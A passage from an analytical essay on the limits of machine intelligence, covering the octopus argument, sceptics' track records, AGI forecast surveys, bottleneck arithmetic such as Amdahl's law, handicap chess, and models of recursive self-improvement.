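But Bender and Koller add a prediction, which makes their position easier to test than the Chinese Room, where Searle granted his program perfect performance. They say that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They don't specify how sensitive, but one example is a plea for help from A, who is being chased by a bear. When they gave GPT-2 the plea, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

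Today's assistants give sensible advice, such as backing away slowly and holding up the sticks to look bigger. This doesn't cleanly refute the claim, because developers also train assistants on images and human ratings, and the claim was about systems trained only on text. Still, models that have only learned to predict text can often continue A's message usefully too. A defender could reply that these models were trained on survival guides, whereas the octopus overheard only two people chatting. That is true, but it would mean the octopus fails because it has too little text, and the original claim was that no amount would be enough. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) had already suggested that the octopus might give a reasonable answer about the bear.

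Bender and Koller also say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, since it has never seen one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence against this. Language models and vision models both represent concepts as lists of numbers, and researchers have found mappings between the two that retrieve the right visual concept from its textual representation. If fitting such a mapping takes some matched words and pictures, those pairs supply a little of the contact with the world that the octopus lacks. But most of the structure must already be in the text, or a few pairs wouldn't be enough to fit the mapping.

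Another of their examples is a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. A program's meaning is defined as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the model shouldn't be able to learn it. Current models often predict correctly what a short program will print. But public code is full of comments and tests that record what functions return, so these models don't meet the example's condition of having no sample inputs or outputs.

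The rest of the dispute is about the word "meaning". *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that meaning lies in the relations between a system's internal states. If so, one has to look inside a model to find out whether it has any. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on which theory of meaning one adopts. Neither view implies an upper limit on machine performance.

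### Lists of people who were wrong

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus would fit on a list of sceptics who turned out to be wrong about machines. Such lists can't show how often sceptics are wrong, partly because their compilers pick the funniest cases.

Suppose sceptics in 1960 made 40 claims that machines would never do some task, and half of the claims are true. By now, machines might have refuted 15 of the false ones. Nobody has confirmed any of the 20 true ones, because no amount of waiting can show that something will never happen. So a historian who lists every settled case will report 15 errors and no successes, even though half the claims are true.

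Lists of failed hype have the opposite fault, because they draw on predictions with deadlines and leave out the ones that came true and now seem obvious. Bar-Hillel collected such failures, including the translation researcher Erwin Reifler's 1957 promise that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. Bar-Hillel then reported what he considered the best estimate, five years. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that those five years had also passed.

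People are listed as having been either right or wrong, even though the same person can be right in one statement and wrong in another. In the survey where he called a goal "altogether" unattainable, Bar-Hillel also warned against systems that produce smooth, grammatical translations with occasional serious errors, because readers would get few clues that anything was wrong. That is one of the main complaints about language models today, but it seldom gets him listed among the people who were right.

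One remedy is to fix the sample before anyone knows the results. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, compiled in 2019, could serve as such a sample. It lists 11 published arguments that methods known at the time wouldn't produce AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some concern missing abilities, such as common sense, causal reasoning and transferring lessons from one task to another. Others concern the need for too much data, or the long history of failed predictions. AI Impacts included arguments that it found plausible or thought other researchers took seriously, and excluded any that were only about inner features such as consciousness. It couldn't have chosen the arguments for having failed, because it compiled the list a year before GPT-3 came out.

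Nobody can score the list as it stands, because few of the entries specify a test and a date. Those that name a task have had mixed results so far. In 2018, Rodney Brooks and Michael Jordan pointed to tasks that had remained unsolved for decades, including open-ended question answering and skilled handling of objects by a robot arm. Millions of people now use chatbots to answer open-ended questions, but robots still fall well short of human hands at general work. The phrase "current methods" is also ambiguous. The transformer dates from 2017, but training models to reason at length came later, and someone defending a prediction could call that a qualitatively new idea. A fair scorer would have to settle such questions without knowing which side each answer helps.

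### Predictions with a date and a judge

Brooks has made himself more accountable than most sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year's Day since. Each entry gives a year before which the event won't happen, a year by which it will, or the label "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. If none has appeared by then, his prediction will be confirmed, whereas a prediction of "never" can't be confirmed at any date.

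In a 2018 essay that AI Impacts quotes, he also guessed that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, so nobody alive today will be able to check his prediction. He compared human-level AI with gravitational waves, which physicists detected 99 years after Einstein predicted them.

Brooks scores his own predictions in his yearly reviews, which is a weakness because it takes judgment to decide whether an outcome matches a prediction. The scores given to the futurist Ray Kurzweil show how much the choice of judge can matter. Armstrong and colleagues divided his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Predictions that came true as late as 2011 were allowed. Of the 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false"; the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. A count that Kurzweil had commissioned found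 127 of 147 predictions correct, or 86%. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for such specific claims and take it as support for his method of extending trends in computing. They add that his generosity in scoring himself is a reason to trust the method more than Kurzweil himself.

### The forecasts of 2026

Current forecasts of AGI look further apart than they are because they define AGI differently. AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the latest large survey has a median forecast of 2047, 13 years earlier than the median of a survey taken a year before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Anyone can enter a forecast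 on the website Metaculus, whose figures here are from July 2026.

| Source | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
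| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a short list of tests, including puzzles like the trophy and the suitcase | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A harder list, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |

Wording matters even within one survey. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' median date for machines being able to do every *occupation* was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the median for every *task*, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's rows are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its experts' median chance of that was 80%, so someone who held both median views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

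Short-term forecasts of AI progress can be checked against results, and their recent errors have mostly been underestimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% by mid-2022, and the best system got 50%. AI experts underestimated progress by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

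Moving every predicted date earlier to correct for this would be rash, because Simon's generation erred just as consistently the other way and benchmark scores can greatly overstate performance in real work. Forecasters also disagree about the underlying progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

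None of these surveys measures a fundamental limit. The researchers' median forecast moved by 13 years in a single year, although the laws of logic and physics didn't change. The 20% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100 combines the views of people who think it is impossible with those of people who expect a war, a ban, a shortage of money or slow progress to delay it. To survey opinion about limits, researchers would have to ask about the premises of an argument, such as whether a computer can calculate all the physics that matters for thought. Even then, a large majority for one answer would be only as convincing as the reasons behind it, and a questionnaire that collects dates and percentages doesn't record those reasons.

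## How much intelligence alone can achieve

How far intelligence helps with a problem depends on what else the problem requires, such as time, data, money or permission. Some futurists expect superintelligence to solve practically any problem, including cancer and ageing, because they think unsolved problems only need a better mind. Taken literally, this is false, because some tasks are impossible for every machine. Sceptics often reply that "intelligence is not magic" and expect much less to change. That is true of intelligence, but it doesn't identify any task at which a superintelligence would fail.

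### Machines whose limits nobody knows

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) based his case against the futurists on Arthur C. Clarke's saying that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." In the version adapted for MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton sees it play films, take photographs and do sums, but he knows nothing of electricity, so he can't tell which other powers are plausible. He might expect the phone to work forever, as a prism does, or wonder whether it can turn lead into gold.

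Brooks argued that people were in Newton's position with AGI. Nobody knew how to build it, so nobody knew its properties, and people could credit it with any power they liked. When he expressed doubts, they told him he didn't understand how powerful AGI would be. No observation can refute that reply, and Brooks called such arguments faith-based.

This is a good objection to an argument, but it doesn't show that the machines would be weak. A person who doesn't know a technology's limits can underestimate it as well as overestimate it. Newton could as easily have denied that the phone would let him talk to someone in China.

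We also know more than Newton did. Physicists worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and it implies that a glowing device must get its energy from somewhere, whoever built it. We therefore already know some of the limits on a future machine without knowing its design.

### Feats that look like magic

Within the laws of physics, people tend to underestimate what skill can do. The blogger Expertium argues this in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025), using human examples:

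- Trevor Rainbolt, who guesses where photographs come from, correctly placed a picture of plain blue sky in Indonesia.
- Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after 20 minutes in a helicopter, and got the number of windows right.
- Magnus Carlsen played chess blindfolded against ten people.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender by talking to them on the phone.
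- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.

If these accounts are accurate, each feat proves that a 20-watt brain can do it. Anyone who had set the limit b based on what seems humanly possible would have set it too low.

Readers of the post objected that the Rainbolt video is a selection of his best guesses and that he credits practice for his skill. They also pointed out that strong chess players find blindfold play easier than outsiders imagine, and that robbers surrounded by police have good reasons to give up. Some readers doubted that intelligence explained any of these examples.

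That last doubt matters less for machines than for people, because a machine can have a skill without being generally intelligent. One reader pointed out that specialised programs have been much better than Rainbolt at his game for years. The objection to the Guzmán example is more serious. His brother ran the business while he was in prison, and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the staff, so his case doesn't show what a clever prisoner could do without money or friends.

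### The returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to work out what is needed besides intelligence to achieve results. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one system. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments.

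He thinks it is wrong to expect such a system to transform the world within days, and equally wrong to expect it to add very little. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, one can ask how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, and what would hold the task back once intelligence was plentiful. He suggests five factors:

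- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity and chaos**, as in long-range weather forecasting.
- **Human institutions.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials all take time to change.
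- **Physical law**, which sets the only constraints on the list that never give way.

Amodei expects a superintelligence to be held up by the other factors at first and then to find ways around many of them. He predicts that it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar claim about technology as a whole, that a century of progress in a decade is likely "even under conservative assumptions".

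### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which two go on thinking and eight on trials. If a machine did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 10/8, or 1.25, times as fast. In general, if thinking takes a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

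If thinking takes up 20% of the time a task requires, and the rest of the work goes no faster, then thinking ten times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of 1.22. Thinking infinitely fast would raise that only to 1.25. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The formula also implies that Amodei's predicted tenfold speed-up is possible only if the part a machine can't shorten takes no more than a tenth of the present total time. In the example, the trials would have to shrink from eight years to one.

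Amodei argues that this is possible. In his view, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb for a trial that compares two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where n is the number of patients in each group and d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation among patients. A weak drug with d = 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients per group, while one with d = 0.5 needs only 64. Regulators also approve drugs with large effects more quickly. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months, and thinks about a year per drug is realistic. Better experiments on cells and animals might make some human trials unnecessary.

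The vaccine is a favourable case, though. Its trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. A drug that slows ageing might take decades to show its effect, as Amodei acknowledges, unless somebody finds an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the result.

The formula measures how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive each year. A machine could increase the number of new drugs without making any single trial faster. If it designed a thousand good drugs at once, and there were enough patients and clinics to test them all at the same time, all of them could be ready after eight years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a machine that selected only drugs that would succeed could produce up to ten times as many new drugs from the same number of trials.

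### Better tools and their limits

Amodei places more hope in new methods of measuring and altering living things. He estimates that major discoveries, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, come about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because a few people make many of them and some could have come years earlier.

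His main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. He writes that biologists had known of the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. His account overstates how much of the delay was a failure of imagination. Researchers noticed the strange repeated DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that it helps bacteria fight viruses until 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have guessed the function sooner, but would still have needed many more genome sequences and some experiments to confirm it.

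Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argue more broadly, in their 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, that economic growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so slower industries matter more. In a simple case, the bottleneck formula shows that if machines did half of all work instantly and the economy needed the other half in fixed proportion, output could only double. Ramani and Wang also expect regulation and people's preferences to slow the use of machines that work well.

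Their conclusion depends on some essential tasks staying hard for machines, which is itself a claim about the limits of machine intelligence. Amodei would reply that a machine able to direct robots and invent new methods could eventually speed up those tasks too.

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) uses the Manhattan Project to test Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses". The United States gathered such a group at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb, but the laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of nearly $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

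These figures show that brilliant designers would have failed without the plants. They don't show that intelligence contributed only 4%, because engineers also had to work out how to build the plants, and the cost of an input doesn't measure how much depends on it.

Mukunda's other example arguably supports Amodei. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his plane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda attributes their success to constant feedback. But they got that feedback by choosing a cheap, fast experiment, which is how Amodei expects intelligence to get around bottlenecks.

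Mukunda is more persuasive about which problems will be difficult for machines. Mathematics, programming and weather forecasting have plentiful data and clear, rapid feedback, whereas cancer research depends on living systems that may take years to respond. He expects machines to solve the problems with fast feedback first, leaving those where extra intelligence helps less.

Some readers think even Amodei concedes too much to the bottlenecks. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around them. For most of them, nobody can be. But someone who predicts a tenfold speed-up needs more than the possibility of a workaround, and has a much stronger case if they can name one, such as using cell cultures to predict what a drug will do in people.

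### Handicap chess

Handicap chess, in which one player starts without some of the pieces, is a way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. A pawn is usually considered worth one point, a knight three, a rook five and a queen nine.

In 2008 the chess engine Rybka played eight games against Vadim Milov, a strong grandmaster. With all its pieces, it scored 1.5 points out of 2, although Milov moved first in both games. When it gave up a pawn as well as the first move, it scored 1.5 out of 4. When it started without a rook and Milov without a knight, it scored 0.5 out of 2. So a deficit of one or two pawns' worth of material was about enough to cancel Rybka's superior skill.

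Eight years later a stronger engine, Komodo, played four handicap games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the ten best players in the world. It started the first two a pawn down. In the third it played without a rook and Nakamura without a knight, and in the fourth Nakamura got four free moves. Komodo drew the first three and won the last. More recently, versions of the engine Leela trained for handicap games have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

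The samples are small, and short time limits favour the machine, but the results still show that skill can offset a real deficit and that stronger engines can offset a larger one.

Skill also stops helping beyond a certain point. In chess, a player with a king and a queen can force checkmate against a lone king within ten moves from almost any position. Computers have checked every case, so even a superintelligence playing the lone king would lose from those positions to an opponent who knows the method.

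A chess engine that starts a knight down wins because its opponent makes mistakes. Chess is therefore relevant to contests between machines and people, such as negotiation, fraud or war, where the other side can also blunder. It is much weaker evidence about drug development, since treating a slow-growing tumour doesn't involve an opponent whose mistakes can be exploited. Chess also has fixed rules and a board that both players can see completely, which most contests lack.

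### The intelligence explosion

One way around a shortage of intelligence is to use machines to build better machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether it would depends on how each improvement affects the search for the next. A simple model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varphi}$$

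A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of the algorithms that train AI. The left side is how fast A improves. The constant c stands for the people and computers working to improve it, and φ (phi) measures how much the current level of technology helps or hinders further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cA^(φ−1), which falls as A rises if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

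The following table shows how many years each doubling takes if A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10% a year:

| Doubling | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5 |
| From 2 to 4 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| From 4 to 8 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 1.25 |
| From 8 to 16 | 23.4 | 6.9 | 0.63 |

With φ at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to ten years, so A would become infinite in year ten. No physical quantity can become infinite, so φ has to fall eventually. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other obstacles to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity.

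A also eventually passes any level when φ is below 1. At 0.5, for example, its percentage growth rate keeps falling if c stays constant. But A can keep growing exponentially if c grows, which is roughly how many industries have sustained progress. Mukunda cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' finding that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

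### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that progress will run into bottlenecks, and that physical resources are limited. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

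Most of these objections are reasons to expect that φ is below 1 or soon will be. The evidence that ideas become harder to find is strong, but it comes from industries whose products, such as seeds, did little of the research. A better AI system, however, can help design its successor. The physical limits will eventually stop growth, though they may allow a great deal of it first.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by a steady amount each time computing power multiplies by a given factor, as Thorstad would expect. But progress could still accelerate if each increase also made AI research much more productive, which makes the point about computing power less decisive.

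### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough. Ramani is one of the team. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if growth speeds up while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. In their basic model, φ has two parts:

$$\varphi = \varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$$

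Each ε is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct part measures how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, apart from help by AI. The product measures the feedback, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up research. For example, if the direct part were 0.4 and the other two elasticities 0.5 and 0.8, φ would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself.

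Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition so that they can use published data. They estimate that algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, which suggests that a 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. They also estimate that the Epoch index rises by 6.5 points when computing power or algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The acceleration is then self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than

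$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 15\%$$

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers weren't clearly above zero. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

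They call this a rough calculation, and the result is sensitive to its inputs. They also list an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that input lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would then be enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Another survey they cite found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain gives only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

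Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration already under way. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each of which takes half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient, by the same bottleneck formula with computing power in place of time. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which stop unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

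Experiments are another possible bottleneck. By one estimate, they used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A million brilliant AI researchers would still have to share the available chips. They could choose better experiments, but nobody knows how much that would make up for the shortage of chips.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of AI research, without improving as fast at tasks in the wider economy. A self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic progress therefore might not bring a cure for cancer sooner.

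### The warning of September 2026

Two weeks later, more than 20 researchers published a much more urgent paper through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they warn that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A single company might then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

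The paper cites Anthropic's figures that AI writes over 80% of the company's approved code, and that the share of research and development it does under only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That is a rapid change, but even if the 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. Increases in the share matter more as it approaches 100%, because the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up at 90% and a hundredfold one at 99%.

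The warning is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which measures the strength of the feedback so far, while the Cambridge paper is about what could happen if AI takes over the research. A government might reasonably prepare for an explosion even if it is only possible. To show that an explosion is likely, the paper's supporters would need evidence that extra AI researchers remain useful when experiments and chips are scarce.

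### Paths beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, set a high standard for superintelligence. It would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They think machines are unlikely to stop near the human level, partly because people can copy a program along with everything it has learned, and run it faster on better hardware. They describe four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, which could combine:

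| Path | Main obstacle or uncertainty |
|---|---|
| More computing power, larger models and more data | High-quality text may run out this decade, and returns may diminish |
| A new kind of algorithm | Nobody can predict when one will appear or what problems it will bring |
| Large groups of cooperating AI systems | Little is known about how such groups behave |
| AI that improves AI | Progress might explode or soon taper off, and there is no precedent to go by |

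The estimate for the first path multiplies three recent trends. Each year, computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together that is roughly a tenfold increase a year, which would compound to ten billion-fold in a decade.

The spending trend can't last that long. Mukunda puts the capital spending of Alphabet and other large technology companies at roughly $760 billion. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the world's economic output within six years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would make the same AI work about four times cheaper each year. If those trends continued, it would be about a million times cheaper after ten years.

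They also list limits that would bind any superintelligence, such as the speed of light and the halting problem. One is that experiments on systems too complex to simulate accurately, such as living bodies and economies, have to run in real time. They add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. To find out, somebody would have to work out which experiments a cure requires and how long the shortest of them could take.
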